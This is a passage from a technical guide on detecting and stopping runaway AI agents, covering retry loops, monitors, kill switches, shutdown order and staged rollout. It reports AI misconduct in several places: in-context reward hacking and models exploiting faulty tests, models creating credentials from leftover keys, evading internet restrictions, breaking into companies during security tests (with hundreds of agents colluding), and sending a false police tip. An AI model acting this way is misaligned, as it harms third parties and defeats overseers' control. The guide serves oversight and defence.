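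Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, produced the same kind of failure in vLLM, a program for serving language models. They sent calls at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 270% for 107 seconds, and then returned it to 60% for 12 minutes. Clients gave up on a call after two minutes. When they didn't retry, service recovered within the 12 minutes. When they retried up to three times, the four attempts per call raised the load from 60% to 240% of capacity, and clients received no answers to calls made after the surge on any of the three models tested.

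In these tests, cancelling the work on a call once the client had given up on it was never enough to restore service. Clients received answers to only 12% to 38% of the calls made after the surge. Each retry joined the back of a queue about two minutes long. It typically reached the processor less than half a second before its own deadline, and then vLLM cancelled it too.

Two other remedies restored service. Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts still left about half of the calls made during the surge unanswered. Attaching each retry to the job already running for the same call meant that every call eventually received an answer. The tests used artificial prompts and a two-minute deadline. After a smaller surge, service recovered despite the retries. If clients waited longer before retrying, it would take a larger backlog to start the same loop.

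Fixing the original fault may therefore not end a runaway. In a blog post on the research that introduced metastable failures, Brooker (2021) agrees that addressing the sustaining loop is better, because many different triggers can start the same failure. Reducing the load slightly may not help either. In an example from Google, a service crashes at 11,000 requests a second and doesn't recover at 9,000. If only a tenth of its servers are still healthy, the load may have to fall to about 1,000. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that serving original requests before retries can prevent such failures without turning away customers.

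### Loops through the objective

A feedback loop can also inflate the metric an operator uses to judge a system. Suppose a support agent is scored on the number of tickets it resolves. If its answers are complete, each customer's problem produces one ticket. If its answers are incomplete and half of them lead to another ticket, the agent resolves an average of two tickets per problem, by the same formula as before. If 80% of them do, a gain of 0.8, it resolves five. The agent's score and the operator's bill both rise, while customers get worse service.

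This can happen without any further training. If the agent's context includes its past answers and their scores, the model can pick up which kind of answer scores well and write more of them. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, credits the concept to Pan et al. (2024). It adds that the problem can arise when one model both writes and judges an answer, because the model may learn to write what it tends to score highly without improving the work.

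Later experiments also found this behaviour. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid et al., 2024) found that letting models reflect on feedback could lead them to ways of gaming a task that they might otherwise have missed. After training on high-scoring outputs from this process, GPT-4o mini edited its own reward function in very rare cases. *COBALT* (2026) gave models coding tasks with faulty tests. The models couldn't change the tests, but even recent ones often exploited the incorrect feedback when they revised their code.

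These results are about the quality of a model's work, so they are only indirect evidence that an agent would drive up its own resource use in this way. They do show that keeping a model's parameters fixed is not enough to prevent the problem. In systems that keep learning after release, training could make the behaviour permanent. EU law requires developers to address feedback loops in high-risk products of this kind.

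A team can detect such a loop by tracking a second measure that the agent doesn't see and can't easily raise, such as the number of customers who have no further trouble for a week. If the number of resolved tickets keeps rising while this second measure stays flat, someone should look at the agent's answers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in training: the rewarded score rose while a hidden measure of safety stayed flat or fell.

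### What to measure

Four signals cover many of the loops described so far.

| Signal | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per unit of progress | The agent has spent $5 since the last completed invoice | Work without clear milestones |
| Repeated actions | The same download has failed three times with the same error | Repeats that differ slightly |
| Growth per turn | One turn adds 10,000 tokens to the prompt | Loops that add little each time |
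| Number of sub-agents | More than ten are running | One agent looping alone |

Spending per unit of progress is the most useful of these because it distinguishes an expensive task from a stuck one. Albergotti's agent was busy the whole time, but a count of newly analysed data would have stayed flat. The evidence of progress has to come from outside the agent. When Zhang and colleagues released extra budget for progress, they counted only milestones that the surrounding program had checked, not claims by the model or its tools.

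To detect repeated actions, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests checking whether the last three outputs or file states are identical, or whether the same error keeps appearing. An exact comparison misses a repeated error if each message contains the time, so the monitor should remove such details before comparing messages.

Counting steps is a poor substitute for these signals. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a limit on consecutive tool-call turns interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at turn 6. When they applied the limit only if the stored text was also growing abnormally, it interrupted none.

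The usage meter can also be wrong. In Zhang and Wang's traces with cancellation, vLLM's counter missed a third to a half of the prompt tokens vLLM had processed, because it records a prompt only when the first word of the answer appears. An operator relying on that counter would have seen low use while most of the work was being wasted.

### A rule for growth

Zhang and colleagues also tested a specific rule for growth. If Δp is the number of input tokens that a turn adds and p₁ is the size of the first prompt, the monitor raises an alarm when

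Δp > A, or when Δp/p₁ > R and Δp > 2,000.

The second condition catches a session that grows quickly from a small start, and the 2,000-token minimum prevents alarms over trivial additions.

| Setting | A (tokens) | R |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,000 | 2 |
| Moderate | 10,000 | 3 |
| Relaxed | 50,000 | 10 |

For example, under the moderate setting, a turn that adds 9,500 tokens raises an alarm if the first prompt had 3,000 tokens (a ratio of 3.2) but not if it had 20,000.

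The moderate rule wrongly flagged 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, both of which began with very small prompts. For five of the six types of attack tested, removing the rule delayed the first alarm by two to four turns and allowed 4.2 to 14.7 times as much cost to build up. But a flat ceiling of 20,000 tokens also caught all six types, with no false alarms. It acted at turn 4.67 on average, compared with turn 2.33 for a slightly adjusted growth rule. For an operator who already has a tight ceiling, adding a growth rule would therefore mainly speed up detection, rather than catch more types of attack.

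The low false-alarm rate may not carry over to coding agents. In TraceLab's Claude sessions, one step in 100 added more than 232,206 tokens of new text. If those figures are comparable, even the relaxed rule would raise an alarm on at least one step in 100.

The rule also misses loops that grow slowly. The invoice agent, for example, might add only 200 tokens with each failed attempt, which would never trigger the alarm. Zhang and colleagues built a test session that added 9,999 tokens per turn, one below the alarm threshold. A separate limit on prompt size stopped it at the third turn, after it had cost about ten cents. Other limits caught sessions that grew more slowly or whose cost came mostly from output.

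### Why rate limits miss slow loops

A rate limit restricts use per minute, hour or day. It must be high enough for normal busy periods, so a loop that stays below it can run indefinitely. The invoice agent spends 15 cents a minute, so a limit of $1 a minute would never stop it, and a month of failed downloads would cost $6,480.

Growing loops can also look harmless for a long time. Suppose the two software agents start with $1 of work a day, and each day's work causes 1.1 times as much the next day. A limit of $100 a day would take effect after about seven weeks, by which time the loop would have cost more than $1,000. Like any daily cap, the limit would then slow the loop but not stop it.

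A limit on the total cost of everything that follows from one original task would catch both loops. Each new task would need a label identifying the original, so that the twentieth generation counts towards the same total as the first. Comparing this week's spending with last week's would also reveal the growing loop, but not the invoice agent, whose spending is constant.

### Judging the whole run

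Some runaways involve no repetition or sudden growth. The laboratory agent might rent one server every hour, each for a plausible reason, and then open a second cloud account. Trajectory monitoring means judging the whole sequence of an agent's actions instead of each action alone. For example, a second model could read the original request and the record of actions, then assess whether the actions still serve the request. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind that can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

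A monitor that rereads the whole record after each step processes as many tokens as the agent itself, which was 40.2 million in the earlier 200-step example. Checking every tenth step reduces this to 4.2 million. Another option is to run simple counters all the time and run the monitoring model only when one of them raises an alarm. The monitor also needs its own cap, since a fault in it could also cause runaway resource use.

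### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if runaways are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs are runaways, and a monitor catches 95% of runaways but wrongly flags 1% of normal runs. It will catch 9 or 10 runaways and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take one person about four weeks. People who have to do this will probably start ignoring the alarms.

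For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one normal run in 10,500. The growth rule's rate of 2 in 1,050 would still produce about 190 false alarms. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.7%, which would produce about 20 to 700 false alarms.

A monitor's error rate per run can be much higher than its error rate per check. If a monitor is wrong in 0.1% of its checks and checks every step of a 200-step run, it will flag about 18% of normal runs, assuming its errors are independent.

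A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, about 9 runaways and 10 false alarms remain. Hou and colleagues had a similar result with source code, where their tool first produced 340 warnings, 272 of them false. After a language model reviewed the warnings, only 6 false ones remained, along with all 68 real loops. Monitoring live runs is likely to be harder, because an unusual but legitimate task could trigger both checks.

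### Which alarms should stop a run

Whether an alarm should stop a run depends on how likely it is to be real and what waiting would cost. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, W the amount a runaway would spend before a person responds, and L the cost of wrongly stopping a normal run. Stopping at once is better if

p·W > (1 − p)·L.

If one alarm in 100 is real and a wrong stop costs $10, stopping the run is worthwhile only when W, the cost of waiting for someone to respond to a real alarm, is more than $990. The invoice agent spends $9 an hour, so even a 12-hour wait would cost only $108, and calling a person is better. The DN42 agent spent about $270 an hour. Calling a person would still be better during the day, when someone could respond within an hour. At night, a 12-hour wait would cost $3,240, so the same alarm should stop the run.

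Pausing a run usually costs less than ending it, because the agent can continue if the alarm turns out to be false. If a pause costs $1 instead of $10, it becomes worthwhile at $99. Pausing is therefore a good default for alarms that depend on judgement. Alarms based on a fixed limit can act automatically, since the operator has already decided what should happen.

| Alarm | Response |
|---|---|
| Total spending or the number of sub-agents reaches its cap | Stop further use |
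| The retry budget runs out | Refuse further retries |
| The same step keeps failing in the same way | Stop retrying it and call a person |
| The agent tries to open an account outside its allowance | Block the action and call a person |
| The trajectory monitor finds the run suspicious | Pause the run and call a person |
| One turn adds an unusual amount of text | Call a person, or pause if spending is fast |
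| Cost per unit of progress is rising | Call a person |
| The score rises but the second measure doesn't | Call a person |

Any alarm that calls a person should have a deadline. If nobody answers within half an hour, for example, the program should pause the run until someone does.

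## Building a kill switch that works

An alarm limits losses only if the operator can then stop the run, and ending the agent's program is often not enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent makes a reservation on another company's service and leaves a message in a queue there. The operator then cancels the task, withdraws the agent's password and sees that its program has ended. All three steps work, but the other service can still act on the reservation because the queue has already accepted the message.

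### What has to stop

| What has to stop | Why it can outlast the agent | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Other programs may use the same access | Refuse further calls at the gateway or provider |
| Running tools | A tool may run as a separate program | End that program |
| Queued and scheduled work | Another service holds it | Delete the entries and timers |
| Sub-agents | Each runs its own loop | Stop each one |
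| Credentials (passwords and digital keys) | Copies work until they expire or someone withdraws them | Revoke them, including any the agent created |
| Rented servers and storage | The provider charges until the rental ends | End the rental |

Rented servers are the easiest to forget. If the operator ends the laboratory agent's program at 6 p.m. on Friday but doesn't shut down its twenty $2-an-hour servers until 9 a.m. on Monday, they cost another $2,520.

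Leftover credentials are dangerous because another agent can find them. During testing at OpenAI, a model found signing keys left over from earlier agent activity and used them to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

To stop everything an agent has started, an operator needs a record of it. Lu's *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends recording each task that an agent starts or delegates, along with the permissions it uses, in a place that agents cannot alter. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work to be sure that nothing the agent started is still running.

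### Do existing stop controls work?

Many toolkits for building agents include a way to cancel a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested cancellation in six of them, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Each test cancelled a run while a tool was working and recorded whether the tool's action still took effect. In all six toolkits, at least one kind of tool completed its action after the toolkit had reported the run as cancelled.

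This fault usually lets through only the action already under way. For the invoice agent that would be one more five-cent download, but for the DN42 agent it could have been another set of servers.

Pausing a run had a similar gap. Five of the toolkits can pause until a person approves an action, but in all five, a second action requested at the same time went ahead during the pause. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, and none of the 694 actions due in later steps did.

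These tests used tiny programs with no language model, so they show that the faults exist but not how often they matter. When Khan added real models, 215 of 1,200 runs included an action during a pause. But Khan had written those tasks to make this possible. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time.

The tests also suggest some remedies. In Temporal, a system for running long jobs, a tool that regularly reported back received the cancellation and stopped, while the same tool without these reports completed its action. Khan also built a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. It blocked all the failures found in the six toolkits and added about a thousandth of a second to each change, but it cannot stop an action that bypasses it.

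### The order of a shutdown

Suppose the laboratory agent has five sub-agents, a queue of simulations and a script on a rented server that starts a new copy of the agent if it hears nothing for a minute. If the operator ends the agent's program first, the script replaces it. If the operator shuts down the servers first, the agent can rent new ones. A safer order is to:

1. Disable anything that would respond to the shutdown by starting more work, such as the restart script.
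2. Withdraw permission to create sub-agents, servers, accounts and credentials.
3. Refuse further model calls.
4. Delete queued and scheduled work.
5. Stop the sub-agents and running tools.
6. Revoke the remaining credentials.
7. End the rentals.
8. Check from outside that everything has stopped.

Lu explains that the restart script comes first because stopping an agent can itself trigger new activity. The operator needs a list of such scripts in advance, because searching for them during an emergency would delay the other steps. Next, the operator withdraws the agent's permission to create things, since the agent could otherwise replace whatever the operator stops.

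The program that ends the rentals needs its own credential, or step 6 would lock it out. When servers account for most of the cost, this program can start as soon as the agent can no longer rent more.

The final check should not rely on the shutdown program's own report. Lu recommends a separate verifier that looks for running processes, pending tasks and working credentials. Checking for these is much easier than judging what the agent was trying to do. Zhu and Wang's version has three possible results: stopped, not stopped and unknown. If a service doesn't answer, the result is unknown, however long the verifier waits.

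Zhu and Wang also tested a shutdown in a small simulation with no real outside services. Neither cancelling the task nor withdrawing the permission centrally prevented an action that was already scheduled. The action failed only when the receiving service also refused requests made under the old permission.

### Comparing designs

| Design | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the process | The agent's own loop | Sub-agents elsewhere, queued work and rented servers |
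| Withdrawing credentials | New requests to those accounts | Requests already accepted, and credentials nobody listed |
| Closing network access | New traffic from the agent's machine | Work on other machines |
| Permissions that expire unless renewed | New requests, even if no stop command arrives | Requests already accepted, and anything done before expiry |

Withdrawing credentials works best when each sub-agent's credential derives from its parent's. Revoking the original agent's credential then invalidates all the others, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. Withdrawing them works badly when an agent shares a password with other programs, because revoking the password stops those programs too.

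Cutting off network access is a blunter method that doesn't require a list of credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. But ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that works through many connected services.

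In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that cuts off model calls. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a stop instruction, Control Room refuses the job's further requests. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests.

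The design doesn't depend on the job obeying an order to stop, but the job's program may keep running without the model, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. If an agent had already written a script to rent servers, cutting off the model would not stop the script.

### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission ends by itself, while the other designs need a stop command to arrive. Suppose the agent's access to a cloud account lasts five minutes and a separate controller renews it every minute. To stop the agent, the controller stops renewing the access, which then ends within five minutes. This works even if the agent's machine is unreachable or the controller has crashed. At the DN42 agent's average rate of spending, five minutes of access would cost about $23.

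A shorter permission lifetime reduces the possible loss but makes the system more vulnerable to controller outages. With a five-minute permission, the controller can be down for almost four minutes without interrupting anyone's work. With a 90-second permission, an outage of just over 30 seconds could stop every healthy agent.

The agent must not be able to renew its own permission, since an agent stuck in a loop could renew it forever. The controller can also require evidence of progress before renewing the permission. If it had renewed the invoice agent's access only after a successful download, the agent would have lost access within minutes on Friday night. Another option is to limit how many times the agent can use the permission, which Zhang's Agent libOS supports alongside expiry dates.

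Expiring permissions leave two main gaps. A service may finish a job it accepted earlier without checking the permission again, and a rented server keeps running unless it has its own expiry time.

### Halting at once or finishing safely

Halting an agent immediately can do more damage than the runaway resource use it stops. Suppose an agent is moving a shop to a new ordering system. It has switched off the old system and needs two more minutes to switch on the new one when an alarm goes off because the agent is spending $5 a minute. Halting it immediately saves $10 but leaves the shop unable to take orders until someone finishes the job by hand.

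Waiting for running jobs to finish can also be the wrong choice. Suppose the operator stops the laboratory agent on Saturday, after its deadline, when its simulations have 12 hours left to run. Letting the twenty machines finish would cost $480 for results nobody needs.

If r is the rate of loss, G the time needed to reach a safe state and H the cost of stopping halfway, finishing safely is better when

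r·G < H.

For the shop, r·G is $10 and H could be a day's orders. For the laboratory, r·G is $480 and H is close to zero. The operator should estimate H for each kind of task in advance, because nobody will have time during an incident.

Even a safe finish should block new work immediately and have a fixed time limit. An ordinary program should carry it out, since the agent's judgement may have caused the problem. An agent under an attacker's control should get no extra time. The security company Check Point makes the same distinction in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, recommending an immediate, automatic stop for a hijacked agent but redirection for one that is merely overzealous. In Check Point's own laboratory tests, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking the dangerous action, and agents offered an alternative completed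 almost as many tasks as they did without protection.

Neither kind of stop reverses what has already happened. If the agent has sent a payment instruction, the operator has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete.

### What each minute costs

The loss before a runaway stops is roughly

rate of loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop).

The DN42 agent spent $6,531 in about a day, or roughly $4.50 a minute. The table applies that rate to the actual case and to three invented ones.

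| How the operator finds out | Detect | Decide | Stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card charge | About 24 hours in all | | | $6,531 |
| Activity log, with the operator asleep | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 1 minute | $2,204 |
| Activity log, with someone on duty | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute | $45 |
| Activity log, with an automatic stop | 5 minutes | None | 1 minute | $27 |

These figures are for a constant rate of spending. If the agent's rate had risen steadily from zero, with the same daily total, the first ten minutes would have cost about 30 cents and the last hour about $530, so delay would have been even more expensive towards the end. The formula also doesn't cover a single large purchase, such as a year's rental paid in advance. A kill switch cannot act in time to prevent that, so the operator needs a cap or a permission that blocks it.

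Deciding to stop a run can take much longer than stopping it. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

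Control Room's 35 seconds would be a huge improvement on that delay, but the figure comes from OpenAI and counts only the time after a stop instruction. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often the system has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA states that its Sentry system can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary, but this is also a company's claim about its own product.

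Detection can take even longer. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police and nobody detected it for 72 days. An executive at Mitiga, which sells threat detection, wrote the article, but the figure comes from Anthropic.

There is much less evidence about ordinary companies. In a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, about 90% were confident they could find and remove rogue agents. Only 26% expected to know within minutes what the agents had affected, according to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*. The survey did not test whether they could do either. OpenAI had a monitor, a reviewer and an automatic stop, and its run still continued for hours.

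### Who may trigger the switch

An automatic trigger suits fast runaways. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can react. For slower runaways, the operator should name one person on each shift who can order a stop without asking anyone else. This matters because a reviewer can acknowledge an alert without deciding anything, as the September incident shows.

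The switch also has to verify who is using it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights on the instructions of a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command should go through a channel with its own login, not through the agent's chat. It also should not delete files, which investigators will need, or transfer rights, which an attacker would want.

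It makes sense to let more people stop an agent than restart it, because restarting it by mistake can bring back the original problem, and an unnecessary pause often does little harm.

When an agent is part of a software product, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer should stop it, a question raised in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. The customer should at least be able to revoke the agent's access to the customer's accounts, which doesn't require the vendor's help.

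### Partial failures and wrongful stops

A shutdown can fail halfway if a server is unreachable or a provider doesn't answer a request to end a rental. The shutdown program should continue with its other steps, retry the failed one a limited number of times, and call a person if it still fails. The operator should assume the server is still costing money until someone confirms it is off.

The kill switch can also fail. If Control Room goes down, the software running the models refuses all requests, which engineers call failing closed. Guidance that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026 also recommends a shutdown policy for when monitors fail or someone tampers with them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

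Failing closed is a sensible rule for research, where an outage delays experiments. It is riskier for an agent that runs a service people depend on. Lu recommends that a trusted replacement take over such a service before the agent stops. If none is available, the operator could let existing work continue during an outage but block anything that adds sub-agents or servers.

A mistaken stop disrupts less work when the switch can target a small group of agents. If 40 agents share one credential, stopping one faulty agent interrupts the other 39. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert, quoted by IT Brew, suggests dividing agents into small groups and giving each workload its own identity, so an operator can revoke each workload's access separately.

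A broad stop is still useful when nobody knows which agents are involved. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. But Check Point warns that users may start looking for ways around the switch if it's often triggered unnecessarily.

### Drills

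Only a test can show whether a shutdown works. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have no access and are doing nothing. It also recommends testing agents in groups. In the Hugging Face incident, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

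A drill with one idle agent would prove very little. A better test agent would have two sub-agents, a slow tool, a job scheduled for the next hour, a credential it created itself and a cheap rented server. The team would stop it without warning the person on duty, then record:

- how long the person took to decide
- when the last action took effect
- whether the scheduled job ran
- whether any credential still worked
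- whether the server appeared on the next day's bill

The team should repeat the drill with the controller switched off and with one machine unreachable, since a real emergency may involve both. It should also repeat the drill after any change to the agent's tools, because a new tool may start work that the shutdown program doesn't track.

### Conditions for restarting

Restarting can cause a second incident if old work is still waiting. While OpenAI's systems for assigning computing capacity to models were paused, other programs kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many model servers out of service, which disrupted several models for about 30 minutes. An operator should therefore clear or review the queue before restarting, then release work gradually.

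A resumed agent may also repeat its earlier actions. In Khan's tests, both versions of LangGraph reran the interrupted step from the beginning, so an action taken before the pause happened twice. An agent that had just rented a server could therefore rent a second one. Three other toolkits avoided this by keeping a record of completed work.

An agent restored from a saved copy may regain permissions that the operator revoked after the copy was made. Agent libOS handles this by letting later revocations override the restored state. Saved instructions and shared files also need checking, since they could restart the same loop.

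The October guidance recommends preserving the models and environments needed for an investigation, then confirming that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before any restart. It also recommends that senior leaders approve the remaining risk. That would be excessive for the invoice agent, whose operator mainly needs to know why it looped, fix the fault and set a cap for the next run.

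Operators can restart an agent with less access than it had before. After the September incident, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In an earlier case, OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. The company turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring and user controls before restoring limited access.

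## Testing before release and releasing in stages

OpenAI wrote its new tests after the failures happened. Before giving an agent access to real money, an operator can find some failures by creating the conditions that cause runaways and seeing what the agent does.

### Tests that provoke a runaway

| Condition | How to create it | What a well-behaved agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tool | Return the same permanent error every time | Stops after a few attempts and reports the problem |
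| Silent tool | Never answer, or answer after the time limit | Checks whether the action happened before repeating it |
| Impossible task | Ask for a record that doesn't exist | Says so with most of its allowance unspent |
| Contradictory stopping conditions | Give two rules that cannot both be met | Asks, or follows the cheaper rule and says so |
| Very long run | Continue for hundreds of steps | Still keeps to limits from its first instructions |
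| Many agents | Run more at once than the operator expects to need | Total cost grows no faster than the number of tasks |
| Play money | Simulate a cloud account with real prices | Rents roughly what the job needs and gives it back |

When testing an agent with a tool that doesn't respond, the tester should let half of the unanswered requests succeed anyway. An agent that repeats each request will then rent some servers twice, and the simulated bill will include both rentals.

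Testers need to mix impossible tasks with difficult but possible ones, or an agent that gives up on everything would pass. Contradictory conditions usually arise by accident, when one person writes an agent's standing instructions and another writes the request. For example, the consultancy might tell its research agent to stop at 30 sources, while a user tells it to continue until every claim has two sources. OpenAI describes a similar case in which a user and a public project gave a model different instructions about where to publish its results, and the model followed the project's.

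Long runs should have their own tests because OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, which a 20-step test would miss. To save money, the tester can start from a saved copy of a long session. In the earlier example of a 200-step run, starting at step 150 would use 17.6 million input tokens instead of 40.2 million.

Tests of multi-agent systems are most informative when repeated with different numbers of agents. If ten agents use ten times as many tokens as one agent, but 100 agents use 300 times as many, the agents are probably creating work for each other.

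In a simulation with play money, the tester can remove the caps and see how far an agent would go. The laboratory agent, for example, could have a simulated account with a quota of 20 machines and a simulated sign-up page for a second account. This run shows whether the agent stops by itself, and the tester should then repeat it with the caps on to check whether they work. Even the run without caps needs a limit on real tokens, because the simulation still uses them.

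The simulation must also have no route to real systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 in which models broke into real companies during security tests. In one, Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model internet access.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose each run has the same chance p of running away, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all end normally is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

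p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Runaways a day at that rate, among 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or zero. But an operator who has seen 3,000 clean runs can't rule out 100 runaways a day. With a working $20 cap, these would cost at most $2,000 a day. Without a cap, the cost has no such limit, so a clean test is a poor reason to omit the cap. If the test includes one runaway, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

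Serious failures can be rare enough for testing to miss. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 runs of its security tests and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. If each break-in came from a single run, the rate was 1 in 47,000, and 3,000 runs would have had a 94% chance of including no break-ins.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running ten tasks 300 times each does not give 3,000 independent runs. If 1% of tasks always cause a runaway, a tester who picks ten tasks has a 90% chance of missing every runaway, however many times each task is run. A tester who ran 3,000 different tasks would almost certainly find some. Changing the model or its tools also weakens the evidence from earlier runs.

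A tester who knows what might trigger a fault can find it in far fewer runs by causing the trigger deliberately. Suppose a certain tool fails in one run in 500, and the agent then loops one time in 20. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, so a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing the loop. If the tester makes the tool fail every time, 59 runs are enough. At $2 a run, that reduces the cost from $60,000 to $118. The method works only for triggers that someone has thought of, so ordinary runs are still necessary.

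### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A test can be more informative if it measures how close each case came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each test query's probability of producing an unwanted response, even if the query didn't produce one in a single attempt. They then used the highest probabilities in a small set of queries to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

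Let Q(n) be the probability that marks off the most dangerous 1 in n queries. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C·n^(−k),

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose the test has 1,000 queries. The tenth most dangerous has a 1 in 100 million chance (10⁻⁸) of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved as n rose tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have about a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about a 1 in 10 chance. A behaviour that looked negligible in the test would be fairly likely for at least one query after release.

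Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. For requests for dangerous information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The method forecast too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method based on a log-normal curve did so 72% of the time. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

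The researchers also tested behaviour closer to resource acquisition. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as telling it to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions. One action increased its power, kept it from being taken offline, or moved important data elsewhere. They used a small sample of instructions to forecast the model's highest probability of choosing that action. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, or by 14 when no instructions in the sample had made that action the more likely choice. The test used artificial multiple-choice questions, so a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent.

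Applying the method to whole agent runs would take a lot of compute. Estimating a probability for each of 1,000 tasks from 100 runs each takes 100,000 runs, more than three times as many as an operator needs to see a 1 in 10,000 fault directly. The method also assumes that test queries resemble the ones the system receives after release. Jones and colleagues also suggest using it for live monitoring, which would reduce this problem because the forecasts would be based on real use.

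Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate the rate of rare harmful answers from fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write those answers, the original's rate is about 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

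Their results also show that a single attempt reveals little. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

These experiments tested single answers from five small models with public internals. A company that rents access to a closed model usually can't alter it this way. The correction is also likely to become unreliable over a long agent run, because it multiplies together one ratio per token. For most operators, testing known triggers is therefore the more practical way to find rare runaways before release.

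### Planning a staged rollout

Since no practical test can rule out rare faults, an operator can limit the damage by first giving a new version a small share of the work. The plan below is for a service with 100,000 runs a day. The last column is a 95% upper bound, assuming no faults appeared during the stage.

| Stage | Runs a day | Minimum wait | Runs in the stage | Possible runaways a day at the next stage |
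|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 100 | 7 days | 700 | 4.3 |
| 1% of use | 1,000 | 30 days | 30,000 | 1 |
| 10% of use | 10,000 | 7 days | 70,000 | 2.1 |
| 50% of use | 50,000 | 7 days | 350,000 | 0.9 |

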